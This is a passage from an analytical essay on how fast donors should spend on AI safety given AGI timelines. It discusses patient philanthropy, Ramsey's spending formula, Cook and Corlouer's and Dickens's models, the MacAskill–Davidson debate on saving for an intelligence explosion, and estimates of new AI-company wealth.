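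Ord recommended field-building and priority-setting first, and research on specific risks in the following decades. But he assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. With a one in three chance of AGI by 2029, it is already time for much of the direct research he would have left until later. Growing the field has also become less valuable if AGI arrives early. A researcher who needs two years of training would contribute one year of work before AGI if it arrives in 2029, and eighteen years if it arrives in 2046.

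Grants can be sorted by when they pay off:

| Pays off | Examples |
|---|---|
| Mainly if AGI comes soon | Monitoring of the models that companies use now, emergency plans, extra staff for experienced teams |
| Mainly if AGI comes later | Doctoral scholarships, new university departments, theoretical research with many steps |
| In either case | Defences against epidemics, protection of AI models from theft, recruitment of experienced people from other fields |

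Flexible resources also belong in the last row. Ord notes that nearsightedness is less of a problem for money, political influence and committed supporters, because people can redirect them once they know what is needed.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off in choosing robust grants. Suppose that a grant for emergency plans does 10 units of good if AGI arrives by 2029, 2 if it arrives between 2030 and 2036, and none if it arrives later. Doctoral scholarships do 0, 4 and 10 units in the same scenarios, and defences against epidemics do 5 in each. These values already allow for how much others will spend in each scenario. With the average weights, scholarships come first at an expected 5.4 units, ahead of defences at 5 and emergency plans at 3.7. With the expert panel's weights, scholarships do 8.9 units and emergency plans 0.6. With the weights of Lifland and colleagues, emergency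 plans do 7.4 and scholarships 1.8. Defences never come first, but they do 5 units whichever forecast is right. A donor who trusts the average gives up 0.4 units by choosing them, a small loss given how much forecasts can change in a few months.

A large funder can also plan for several possible AGI arrival dates by dividing the work among teams. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for short timelines, while its thematic teams hedge across dates. Cotton-Barratt similarly suggests separate efforts for different scenarios, which avoids the need for one strategy that handles them all well. A small donor can get a similar result by funding what larger funders don't already cover.

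### Objections to betting on short timelines

If funders spend heavily to prepare for early AGI and 2029 passes without it, they may look foolish and find it harder to win attention for AGI that comes later. Cotton-Barratt took this worry seriously but thought people could guard against it. One way is to publish the probabilities behind a decision. A donor who publishes a 33 percent chance of AGI by 2029 is saying that it probably won't arrive by then. This protection is weakest for policy groups, since officials may remember a warning without the percentage attached to it.

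Cotton-Barratt also thought that people had avoided working on scenarios where AGI arrives early because they feared looking foolish. Few want to spend years on work that will probably seem wasted afterwards. That was plausible in 2015, when most people expected AGI to be decades away, but is less so now. When the Effective Altruism Forum revived Ord's essay in January 2026, the commenter Clara Torres Latorre wrote that people with short timelines dominated the discussion more than their view deserved.

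Another objection is that if funders rush to plan for short timelines, slow work will lose the money it needs. In the same discussion, the commenter Mjreard argued that the field should have spent more of the past decade on growth and less on research, because it is still short of talent and influence. Donors who bet on early AGI can reply that if it does not arrive, they will have time to return to slow work. This is a good reply for work that takes two or three years, but a weaker one for a doctoral programme or long-term theoretical research, where later funding cannot make up for the lost years. A funder that moves most of its budget towards early AGI should keep enough in these slow projects for them to continue.

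Three years may also be too short for extra money to help much. New organisations need months to hire, and companies may already have fixed their plans. If delays halve the value of a dollar spent on the earliest scenario, its advantage over the latest scenario falls from a factor of 7.3 to about 3.7, so it still comes first. If delays cut that value to a tenth, the latest scenario becomes the better target. The case for prioritising short timelines is therefore strongest for grants to teams that can start at once.

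The shortest forecasts depend partly on what governments and companies choose to do. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they argue for a pause. If donors help bring about a pause, they make that early date less likely and give slow work, such as research and training, more time to produce results. A donor who funds work towards a pause therefore has an extra reason to fund research and training too.

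## Calculating how fast to spend

After choosing which AGI arrival dates to prepare for, a donor still has to decide what share of its capital to give away each year. A foundation with $1 billion that spends 3 percent a year gives $30 million in the first year and can probably continue indefinitely on its investment returns. At 30 percent, it gives $300 million in the first year and has less than a third of its capital left after four years. Published calculations of the best rate range from almost nothing to about a third of capital a year. Much of the spread comes from different assumptions about how fast unspent money grows and what it will be worth once AGI exists.

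### Patient philanthropy

The best-known argument for waiting comes from Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. US stocks returned over 7 percent a year after inflation during the past century, which doubles money about every ten years. In an interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell explains why a donor can expect to gain from such returns. Suppose making someone better off will cost 4 percent more next year than now because people are getting richer. Investors who cared equally about both years would accept a 4 percent return, but most people are impatient, so they demand, say, 6 percent. A patient donor can invest at 6 percent and do about 2 percent more good for every year of waiting.

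*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares giving cash to the poor now with investing it to give later. Global stocks have returned about 5.2 percent a year after inflation, while the income threshold for the poorest tenth of the world has risen by 2.62 percent a year. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, a gift invested for 20 years does about 64 percent more good than the same gift made today. The essay doesn't make this calculation for existential risk because nobody knows how the cost of reducing it changes over time.

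Other funders can make waiting even more attractive. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models donors who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the impatient donors pay for everything early on, and the patient ones spend nothing until later. In a reply under *Phil Trammell: the case for ignoring the world's current problems*, Trammell estimates that a patient donor who shares a narrow cause with one equally rich but impatient funder would wait about fifty years. A donor who wants to raise human consumption in general might have to wait a thousand years, and would probably lose the money before then.

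*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) concludes that patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. This assumes that the donor cares as much about people in a century as about people now, that the cost of doing good rises more slowly than investments grow, and that later opportunities are about as good as today's. It also assumes a low discount rate, which for a patient donor is the yearly chance that saved money becomes useless or stops serving its purpose, for example because humanity dies out, a government seizes the fund, or its trustees abandon its values.

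*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* collects rough figures for these dangers. Governments in developed countries almost never confiscate everything an investor owns. Trammell's quick look at long-lived institutions suggested that about 0.5 percent fail or drift from their values each year. Individuals are much less reliable, and surveys of people in effective altruism imply that about 10 percent stop acting on their commitments each year. An individual should therefore give much faster than an institution would, or hand the money to an institution if they want to wait.

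The essay turns a discount rate into a spending rate with a formula that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928:

share spent each year = (rη − r + δ)/η

Here r is the investment return, δ is the discount rate, and η measures how steeply returns to spending diminish. If each doubling of spending brings the same progress, η is 1 and the formula reduces to δ. A donor with a 1 percent discount rate then gives away 1 percent a year, whatever the investment return. Higher returns make waiting more worthwhile but also leave more to spend, and these effects cancel. With η at 2 and a return of 5 percent, the same donor should give 3 percent a year.

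Trammell guessed in 2020 that people in effective altruism were spending about 5 percent of their assets a year, which he thought was a little high. He thought there was about a one in three chance that within five years he would favour less saving. Some writers who care just as much about the far future already disagreed with him. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* tentatively recommends spending over saving to both patient and urgent donors. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, points out that poor people who receive cash today could put it in an index fund themselves.

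Trammell made an exception for AI. If transformative AI is likely within a decade, donors have an important but brief chance to influence it and should spend a lot now. AI could also make later philanthropy useless, by ending civilisation or by making everyone rich. Adding a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction to the discount rate would raise the spending rate by only about one percentage point. The case for spending quickly is much stronger when money can lower the risk.

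### A two-period example

A small model shows how the chance of AGI competes with investment returns. A donor spends a share x of the capital now and invests the rest, which grows g-fold before a second round of grants. Spending an amount s in either round does s^0.3 units of good, so doubling the spending adds 23 percent. With probability p, AGI arrives before the second round and makes the saved money useless. The expected good is:

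x^0.3 + (1 − p) × [g(1 − x)]^0.3

At the best split, moving one more dollar between the rounds makes no difference. Setting the two marginal values equal gives:

x/(1 − x) = [(1 − p) × g^0.3]^(−1/0.7)

| Chance of AGI before the second round | Growth of saved money | Best share to spend now |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 67% |
| 50% | 10-fold | 50% |
| 20% | 10-fold | 34% |

In the first case, doubling the money does not make up for a 50 percent chance that it becomes useless. The donor still saves a third, because the first dollars spent in the second round would do far more good than the last dollars spent in the first. In the second case, the savings grow tenfold, which doubles what they can achieve (10^0.3 is about 2). That offsets the 50 percent chance of AGI, so the donor splits the money equally between the two rounds. If the chance of AGI falls to 20 percent, the savings will probably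 still be useful, so the donor saves about two thirds.

The donor loses little by missing the best split by a moderate amount. In the first case, spending half now instead of two thirds lowers the expected good by about 1 percent. Spending a fifth lowers it by 10 percent, and spending everything lowers it by 25 percent.

How steeply returns diminish matters more. If the exponent is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the best share in the second case drops from 50 to 15 percent, because a large second round is less wasteful. With logarithmic returns, the share is 67 percent and growth doesn't affect it, as in Ramsey's formula.

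The example also assumes that AGI makes money useless as soon as it arrives. The philosopher Will MacAskill expects money to stay useful during an intelligence explosion. Carol N replies in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) that other donors will have plenty of money by then.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) replaces the two rounds with continuous time and looks for the spending schedule that maximises the chance that AGI goes well. It assumes a single funder who controls all the money the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk.

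The funder has stocks of money, research and influence. Research covers whatever would help make AGI safe if the funder had full control of the system, including technical knowledge and trained people. Influence is the funder's actual control over AI development, which may come from personal contacts or from legislation. The funder spends an amount a on research and b on influence each year. With Cook's guesses for most of the constants, the stocks change at these yearly rates:

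Money: M′ = rM − a − b

Research: R′ = a^0.3 − 0.03R

Influence: I′ = c × b^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Money starts at $4 billion and grows at a rate r that begins at 20 percent and falls towards 8.5 percent. The initial rate is far above normal investment returns because it includes money from new donors. Doubling a year's spending produces 23 percent more new research and 15 percent more new influence. Each year, 3 percent of research becomes outdated and influence fades by 25 percent, so half of the influence is gone in under three years.

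The third equation includes I^0.3 because existing influence makes it easier for a funder to gain more, through trust and reputation. The factor c, which represents competition, was 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022. It eventually falls to 0.02, when influence costs fifty times as much as in 2015.

Research and influence combine into preparedness, S:

S = [γR^0.3 + (1 − γ)I^0.3]^(1/0.3)

The constant γ sets how much research matters relative to influence. Each can partly replace the other, but a funder with excellent research and no way to get companies to use it is poorly prepared.

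The chance that AGI goes well, Q, then follows an S-shaped curve:

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

Here k sets the steepness of the curve, and S₀ is the preparedness needed for an even chance of success. In Cook and Corlouer's medium case, k is 0.1 and the chance of success is 10 percent if AGI arrives immediately. Ten more units of preparedness raise the chance to 23 percent, and further steps of ten raise it to 45, 69 and 86 percent. Extra work therefore raises the chance most near the middle of the curve. It adds little at first for a funder starting from very low preparedness, and little for one who is already well prepared.

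Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the last step averages over the possible dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

Here p(t) is the probability of AGI arriving around time t, and Q(t) is the chance of success given what the funder has built by then. The last factor is a 2 percent discount rate for other catastrophes that would make the work irrelevant. A computer searches for the spending path that maximizes U, using optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing a whole path over time.

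Users can add a "fire alarm", a short period in which the funder knows that AGI is about to arrive and can quickly spend some of the remaining money. Cook guessed that this period might last six months and that the funder could spend a tenth of the money in that time. The main results do not include a fire alarm.

### What the model recommends

Cook and Corlouer ran nine cases, combining three median dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty. If AGI arrived immediately, the probability of it going well would be 25 percent in the easy case, 10 percent in the medium case and 4 percent in the hard case. The curve is also flatter when safety is harder. The table gives approximate average annual spending from 2022 to 2030 as a share of capital.

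| Difficulty of safety | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Shorter timelines call for faster spending however hard safety is. Harder safety problems also call for faster spending if AGI is near, because the funder has to build preparedness quickly, but they call for slower spending if AGI is decades away. A burst of spending would then barely raise the chance of success, so the funder does better to save and spend steadily. In every case the funder splits the money about equally between research and influence.

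At the time, the community was spending at most 3 percent of its AI risk capital a year. Compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39 percent in the medium case with a 2030 median, and by less than 2 percent in the hard case with a 2050 median. Compared with spending only the investment returns, which keeps the capital constant, the gain was generally 5 to 15 percent. These gains are relative, so a 15 percent improvement would raise a 20 percent chance of success to 23 percent, which is still a large benefit for a change that costs no extra money.

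With ten times as much starting capital, the funder spends a much larger share each year to reach the steep middle of the curve right away, and U roughly doubles. With a tenth as much, the funder saves in order to reach the steep part later, and U falls by about 70 percent. The funder spends faster if the discount rate is higher or returns diminish less steeply. Slower capital growth lowers the best spending rate, but that rate stays above both the growth rate and the community's 2022 spending rate.

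A fire alarm raises U by 36 percent if the funder can spend a tenth of the money over six months, and by 56 percent if it can spend a fifth over a year. Surprisingly, the alarm also makes it worthwhile to spend faster beforehand. These figures are unreliable because they depend on the unit of money. In the equations, research grows with spending to the power 0.3 in normal times and to the power 0.05 during the alarm. If the unit is a million dollars, spending $100 million produces about three times as much research in normal times as during the alarm. If the unit is a billion, the same sum produces almost twice as much during the alarm as in normal times. The nine main cases don't have this problem because none includes an alarm.

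In November 2022 Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, and looked for simple spending rules that did well on average. The best fixed rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, the best choice was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. All of these rates are far below 35 percent. Cook used few samples and called the results preliminary, but they are more useful than the table to a donor who cannot say how hard safety is.

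### Why Dickens's model favours slower spending

Michael Dickens, a donor who writes about the timing of gifts, built an earlier and simpler model with six inputs in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*. In the model, donors choose once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. AGI arrives at an unknown date and kills everyone unless total research has reached an unknown threshold. If humanity survives, the donors' benefit grows logarithmically with the capital they have left.

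If the median date for AGI is about ten years away, the best rate is 5 percent a year in the first decade and 1 to 2 percent afterwards. With a median around 2050, spending peaks at 3 percent a year. If the median is a century away, the donors spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year. Like Cook and Corlouer, Dickens finds that shorter timelines call for faster spending, but Cook and Corlouer's rates are five to seven times as high when the median is about a decade away.

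The clearest reason for the difference in spending rates is how the models value leftover money. Cook and Corlouer count only the chance that AGI goes well, so money left afterwards is worth nothing, while in Dickens's model it still does good. An earlier draft of Dickens's model gave leftover money no value and produced much higher spending, at some points 100 percent of the budget. Dickens added the value because donors who can buy only safety research will obviously spend heavily on it. Donors who plan to fund other things after AGI should therefore lean towards Dickens's rates, and those who expect money to be useless by then towards Cook and Corlouer's.

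Diminishing returns widen the gap. Dickens assumes that donors can turn any sum into research instantly, so they can wait and then buy a lot at once. With Cook's exponent of 0.3, $1 billion spent in one year buys only a fifth as much research as $100 million a year for ten years. Cook's assumption is closer to how laboratories grow. Dickens's model also omits influence, which becomes more expensive over time in Cook and Corlouer's model.

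Part of the difference is only apparent, because a funder whose capital grows at 20 percent a year can spend 20 percent without becoming poorer, while at ordinary market returns spending 5 percent uses up most or all of the growth. Cook's simulation, in which growth is uncertain and capital can shrink, gives results much closer to Dickens's upper figure.

In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) considers how quickly to empty a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction for grants made later. Dickens has since changed the assumption about leftover money, and now treats it as worthless after the "singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world. The goal is to donate an equal amount every year until then. If the singularity were certain to be ten years away, and ignoring investment returns, the donor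 would give 10 percent of the starting capital each year. When the date is uncertain, the donor has to weigh the risk of running out too early against the risk of leaving money unspent.

### Limits of the models

Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 inputs that users can set, and few have much evidence behind them. Cook admits to spending at least five minutes on each guess, and sometimes no more. The results also depend on the choice of what to model. In a second version, the funder draws on a single stock of money, skills and trust to do work that goes out of date quickly. The best rate is then 5 to 10 percent of the stock a year if the median estimate for AGI's arrival is 2030, and at most about 3 percent if it is later.

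The paper describes the omission of outside safety research as the model's biggest weakness. The omission is harmless if universities and companies do little of this research, but if they do a lot, the funder's own spending schedule hardly matters. The problem is most serious if AGI is far off, because outsiders then have more time to contribute.

The model also assumes that returns to spending stay constant over time. In practice, grants made this year can create organisations that use money well next year, which favours spending early on the field's capacity to grow. The model assumes that spending cannot delay AGI, so it undervalues policy work that might. Its equations have no exact solution, and the schedule the computer finds may be better than similar schedules but not the best possible one.

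When a donor controls only part of the field's money, saving a dollar may lead another donor to spend a dollar more. Trammell suggests that donors who think the field as a whole is spending too slowly should give everything now, and that those who think it is spending too fast should save everything. The rates in the models are targets for the whole field, so a small donor can ignore them when setting a personal schedule, but a funder as large as Coefficient Giving cannot, because its own rate largely determines the total.

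### What newer timelines change

The model's inputs date from October 2022. Cook and Corlouer assumed that their funder had about 15 percent of the wealth committed to effective altruism, which they estimated at $32.3 billion. More than half of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which collapsed a month later. The complaint that funders were spending too little was also about a spending rate of at most 3 percent. Coefficient alone now expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, which would be a quarter of the $4 billion in the model. The true rate depends on how much capital donors have set aside since, and some commitments will take years to pay out.

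Forecasts have also changed. In 2022, a median of 2030 put AGI eight years away. The Metaculus median from February 2026 is 2033, seven years away, so it now fits the 2030 column, where rates are 25 to 35 percent. The median among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, if AGI comes this century, is 2050. That is 24 years away, so it falls between the 2040 and 2050 columns, where rates are 5 to 18 percent. These rates are probably too high for a donor whose capital grows only at market rates.

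Ramsey's approach offers a simpler check. If returns are logarithmic and money is useless after AGI, the best share to spend in the first year is one divided by the expected number of years until AGI. If AGI again arrives after 3, 7 or 20 years in the three scenarios, the average of the forecasts implies an expected 11.5 years and a spending rate of about 9 percent. Lifland and colleagues' forecast implies 5.5 years and 18 percent. The expert panel's forecast implies about 18 years and a rate of 6 percent or less, because many of its members expect AGI well after 2046.

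For a large funder whose forecast is near the average, 9 percent is a reasonable starting point, close to the 8 percent from Cook's simulation. The funder has reason to spend faster because influence is getting more expensive and new organisations need time to grow, but has reason to spend more slowly if it plans to use money after AGI. The rate also depends on how much a dollar achieves in each scenario, as Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues.

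The donor should repeat the calculation as time passes. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2029 and the other forecasts are unchanged, the expected wait from then is almost 13 years, and the best rate falls to about 8 percent. Donors in Dickens's older model also slow their spending once the median date passes without AGI.

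## Giving now or saving for a period of much faster AI progress

The best spending rate depends heavily on whether money will still be useful once AI does most AI research. In 2026 this question became a public dispute over what donors with very large fortunes should do. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argue that these donors should invest most of their money now and give it away during the intelligence explosion. They make this argument in a Forethought podcast about their unfinished research, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*

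According to Carol N, a draft by MacAskill estimates that a large donor might want to give 5 percent of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. A reply that Manifund published in August recommends 30 to 50 percent. For a donor with a $1 billion budget, that would mean giving $300 million to $500 million over about three and a half years, rather than $50 million.

Spending 9 percent a year, the rate Ramsey's formula gave for average timelines, would use up about 27 percent of the capital over the same period if the capital did not grow. That is close to the lower end of the reply's range. But the 9 percent rate depends on the assumption that money is useless after AGI, which MacAskill and Davidson reject.

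### The case for saving

MacAskill and Davidson think donors who take transformative AI seriously should expect very high investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum. They argue the market does not seem to have priced in what AI could do. A tenfold gain by the end of 2029 would require the money to almost double every year.

They also reject the idea that donors should treat AGI as a deadline for spending. Many outcomes lie between AGI killing everyone and making everyone rich, the two prospects that might lead a donor to hurry. In a 2025 comment on *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, Caleb Maresca worried that AI could displace almost all human labour. Billions of people without savings might then need help, and most new income would go to those who already owned capital. MacAskill and Davidson have a related worry, that only a small elite will be able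 to get superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. Donors with money left could pay for wider access to this advice.

MacAskill and Davidson's argument about labour matters most for large donors. Organisations are hard to expand today because they must find, hire and train people. If AI could fully substitute for human workers, a donor could buy more work without waiting for anyone to learn the job. MacAskill and Davidson would direct AI systems to research information security, defences against biological attacks, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). They would also fund neglected subjects that need no laboratory, such as population ethics and the theory of collective choice.

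Abundant intellectual work would also make whatever depends mainly on it cheaper, and institutions such as the patent system may stop making sense. Large institutions adapt slowly, so MacAskill and Davidson expect a window of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster. If an investment grows tenfold and AI does the same work at a tenth of today's price, each dollar invested now would later buy 100 times as much work as it would today.

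MacAskill does not want donors to stop giving altogether. Carol N quotes him as saying that current opportunities are worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is less than the $1.85 billion that funders already expect to give to AI safety in 2026. He divides philanthropy into ordinary giving, investing to give more later, and spending now to make giving faster and better at the crucial time. He thinks the third will often look best.

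### Doubts about saving

MacAskill and Davidson themselves raise several doubts about saving. Donors' values may change over a long saving period, and donors have more reason to keep a fortune that has grown a hundredfold. One remedy is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. Other donors may take the best opportunities first, and a richer world may offer worse ones. Spending too much too fast can also attract grifters or distort a field.

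MacAskill's biggest worry is that good philanthropy might depend on learning from the real world one step at a time. A foundation makes a grant, sees what happens and makes a better grant. AI could analyse each result in seconds, but it could not shorten the year it takes to open a clinic or try out a new government rule. If such steps limit how fast donors learn, a donor who starts late will be inexperienced when the most money is available.

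The case for waiting is also much weaker for small donors, who do not run into diminishing returns by giving everything at once.

Outsiders question the investment returns. A commenter on Manifund's newsletter wrote that anyone who could reliably earn so much should start a competitor to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm. Another replied that no special skill was needed, because obvious investments such as Nvidia and Anthropic had done far better than the market over the past couple of years. Those gains are good evidence that the market underestimated AI in the past, but weaker evidence that it still does. Company size also limits returns. Anthropic was worth about $900 billion in May 2026, so a tenfold rise is easier to imagine than a hundredfold one, which would make it worth $90 trillion, most of what the world economy produces in a year.

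### The case for giving before 2030

In reply, Carol N accepts that AI investments may do very well, but objects mainly that future donors hold the same investments. People at Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged large sums but cannot yet sell the shares to pay them. When AI stocks rise, their fortunes rise too, so a donor who holds AI stocks and waits does not become richer relative to them.

The reply illustrates this with a simple rule that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all philanthropic funding. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of the total. If the donor instead waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting to give will have grown to $1 trillion a year, and the donor will supply about 1 percent of the total.

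These numbers are extreme. The $100 billion is the top of a published range and covers all causes. If only $3.7 billion a year of the new money went to the donor's own cause, that money would grow to $37 billion, and the donor's $10 billion would be 21 percent of the total. By the reply's rule, giving now would still be better, but by a factor of about 2.4 instead of 50.

Carol N also doubts that the later period will suit donors as well as MacAskill expects. If AI can replace all human labour and a foundation hands its work to an AI that it believes to be aligned, people may already have lost much of their influence. Carol N would rather use today's imperfect AI for good purposes while people still have control.

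A commenter in a forum discussion of the reply quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who more harshly calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". Mowshowitz argues that by the time the money has grown, either people will be dead or will have lost, or things will be going well, with plenty of funding and no decisive opportunities left. He also objects that investing in AI may speed up the danger.

This leaves out the case that interests MacAskill most, in which humanity survives but its future could still be much better or much worse. As Carol N explains in that discussion, MacAskill thinks good futures differ enormously in value, so aiming for the best one can matter more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees has more reason to wait, because ways to influence what follows the intelligence explosion may be clearer while it is happening. A donor who mainly wants to prevent extinction or a loss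 of control needs to fund work that takes effect before the most dangerous systems exist.

MacAskill continued the argument in October with Mia Taylor in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). The paper discusses buying AI labour during the intelligence explosion and why wealthy donors should consider handing much of their giving to others. By late November, Forethought's *William MacAskill* page still listed no paper on the timing of gifts, so the 5 percent figure remains provisional.

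### How much new money is coming

The reply's argument depends on how much other donors will bring. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe made the best-known estimate. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, adds up three sources at May 2026 valuations:

| Source | Calculation | Assets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, at $850 billion | about $220 billion |
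| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of a stake of about 13%, at $900 billion | about $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | Charitable accounts, including company matching | about $60 billion |

The total is about $370 billion. If the donors gave away 10 percent a year, they would add $37 billion, or about 6 percent, to the $600 billion Americans give annually.

The estimate for the founders counts the 80 percent of their wealth they have pledged to give away. Their combined stake could be 12 to 18 percent. For the employees, Ransohoff starts from an outside estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion, made when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling that with the company's valuation gives $51 billion to $103 billion. With the full ranges, the total is roughly $360 billion to $450 billion, so $370 billion is near the bottom of the range.

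In July, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving put the total at perhaps $400 billion in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public discussion with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich. A 10 percent annual payout would be $40 billion. As the technology news site TNW points out, Berger's figure essentially restates Ransohoff's model, so it adds little independent support.

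Berger warns that the total depends on two potentially volatile companies. Each additional $100 billion in OpenAI's value adds $26 billion to the foundation's assets. Each additional $100 billion in Anthropic's value adds about $10 billion from the founders and, if employees' charitable holdings grow in proportion, $7 billion from the employees.

The payout rate is even less certain:

| Assumption | Assets | New giving per year |
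|---|---|---|
| Valuations double and donors give 15% a year | $740 billion | $111 billion |
| All donors give 10% | $370 billion | $37 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation gives 5%, the others 10% | $370 billion | $26 billion |
| All donors give 1.5% | $370 billion | $6 billion |

The last row uses Reich's figure for the wealthy in earlier booms, who gave away about 1 to 1.5 percent a year despite public campaigns urging them to give more. Reich particularly dislikes donor-advised funds. The law sets no minimum payout for them, and the companies that run them earn fees on money that stays invested. Wealth advisers are marketing these funds to newly rich Anthropic employees, who are mostly young and busy.

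Berger is less worried, since donor-advised funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average. Reich replies that payouts vary widely, with some donors emptying their accounts within a few years and others never doing so. Ransohoff's estimate of 10 percent is between that average and the usual 5 to 9 percent for foundations. Reich also thinks the estimate could be far too low, because donors who believe AGI will bring abundance within 10 or 20 years have reason to give quickly, while there are still problems for philanthropy to solve.

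The OpenAI Foundation holds more than half of the assets and may be the slowest to spend. Reich notes it has pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, which is less than half a percent of its assets. It has also committed $25 billion without setting a period. Even over five years, that would be only about 2 percent of its assets a year. Berger suspects the law will eventually treat it as a private foundation, which must pay out 5 percent a year.

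Anthropic's donors need to be able to sell their shares. Fortune reported that the company filed to go public in October 2026, but employees usually have to wait months after a listing before they can sell. The new giving will therefore probably start well below $37 billion a year.

Nobody knows what share of the new money will go to AI risk. Berger expects historically large increases in giving for AI safety and for beneficial uses of AI, but thinks donors outside these areas may support much existing work. Smith reports that Coefficient is a favourite of Anthropic executives and likely to be one of the two main vehicles for the new money, but Berger expects new donors to defer to organisations like Coefficient for well under half of it. If a tenth of $37 billion a year went to AI risk, that $3.7 billion would be twice what funders expect to give in 2026.

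### How other people's money changes the best split

The two-period example, in which a donor spends a share x now and saves the rest for a second round, can include this new money. Savings grow tenfold and AGI sets no deadline. In the second round, other donors add K times the first donor's present fortune. The good done is:

x^0.3 + [10(1 − x) + K]^0.3

If there are no other donors, the best share to spend now is 27 percent. It rises to 54 percent if others later bring 10 times the donor's present fortune, and to 81 percent if they bring 20 times. If they bring 27 times or more, the donor should spend everything now. The more money others bring to the second round, the less each extra dollar achieves there, so the donor's own dollars are more useful in the first.

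This assumes that the other donors spend nothing now. They might instead spend an amount equal to the donor's whole fortune in the first round. In that case, if they later bring 20 times the donor's fortune, the best share of the fortune for the donor to spend in the first round drops from 81 to 9 percent. If they later bring 10 times, it drops from 54 percent to zero, because the first round already has enough money.

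With tenfold growth, the last dollar does equal good in both rounds when total spending in the second is 27 times that of the first (10^(1/0.7) is about 27). If the second round will be larger than that, the next dollar should go to the first. A 50% chance that saved money becomes useless lowers the break-even ratio to 10.

The table applies this to AI risk, on the assumption that existing funders give $1.85 billion in each round and new donors give only in the second. The new donors' money is worth $3.7 billion at today's valuations and grows with AI investments.

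| Growth of AI investments | Second round relative to first | Break-even if saved money stays useful | Break-even if it has a 50% chance of becoming useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 21 | 27 | 10 |
| 100-fold | 201 | 720 | 270 |

The next dollar does more good now in both cases if growth is twofold, and more good later in both if growth is hundredfold. At tenfold growth, the low end of MacAskill and Davidson's range, the better time to give depends on whether money stays useful. If a fifth of the new money went to AI risk instead of a tenth, the ratio at tenfold growth would be 41, and giving now would be better whether or not money stays useful.

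Doubts about the new money strengthen the case for saving. If the new donors give away only 1.5 percent a year and growth is tenfold, the second round is just 4 times as large as the first, and a donor who saved would face little competition. Carol N's argument is strongest if there is a lot of new money and it arrives quickly once it becomes available.

How steeply returns diminish matters as much as the amount of new money. With logarithmic returns, which match Carol N's rule about shares of funding, the next dollar should go to the first round in every row. Returns diminish less steeply with an exponent of 0.6 than with 0.3, and the next dollar should then go to the second round in every row unless saved money might become useless. In effect, MacAskill's claim about labour is that returns will diminish less steeply once donors can buy work without hiring. With an exponent of 0.6, tenfold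 growth and no other donors, the best share to spend now is 3 percent, close to the 5 percent in his draft.

A donor who does not know which exponent is right can compare how much good each mistake would lose. The following figures assume a donor acting alone and tenfold growth. With an exponent of 0.3, spending 40 percent now loses less than 1 percent of the achievable good, even if saved money has an even chance of becoming useless. Spending 5 percent loses about 5 percent if saved money stays useful and 14 percent if it has an even chance of becoming useless. With an exponent of 0.6 and no deadline, spending 40 percent loses about 13 percent and spending 5 percent loses almost nothing. Spending 30 to 50 percent now is therefore safer for a donor unsure about both the exponent and whether saved money will stay useful. Spending 5 percent is reasonable only for someone fairly confident that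 money will stay useful and that AI will let philanthropy expand very quickly.

### Why organisations need money early

Absorptive capacity grows slowly, and money given early increases it. The two-period example leaves this out because it assumes that money becomes useful work as soon as it arrives. Suppose a new laboratory can double its budget each year without doing worse work. If it starts with $2 million in 2027, it can use $16 million in 2030. If it starts with the same amount in 2026, it can use $32 million in 2030. The earlier start costs $2 million in 2026 and creates room for another $16 million in 2030, when new donors may be looking for somewhere to give.

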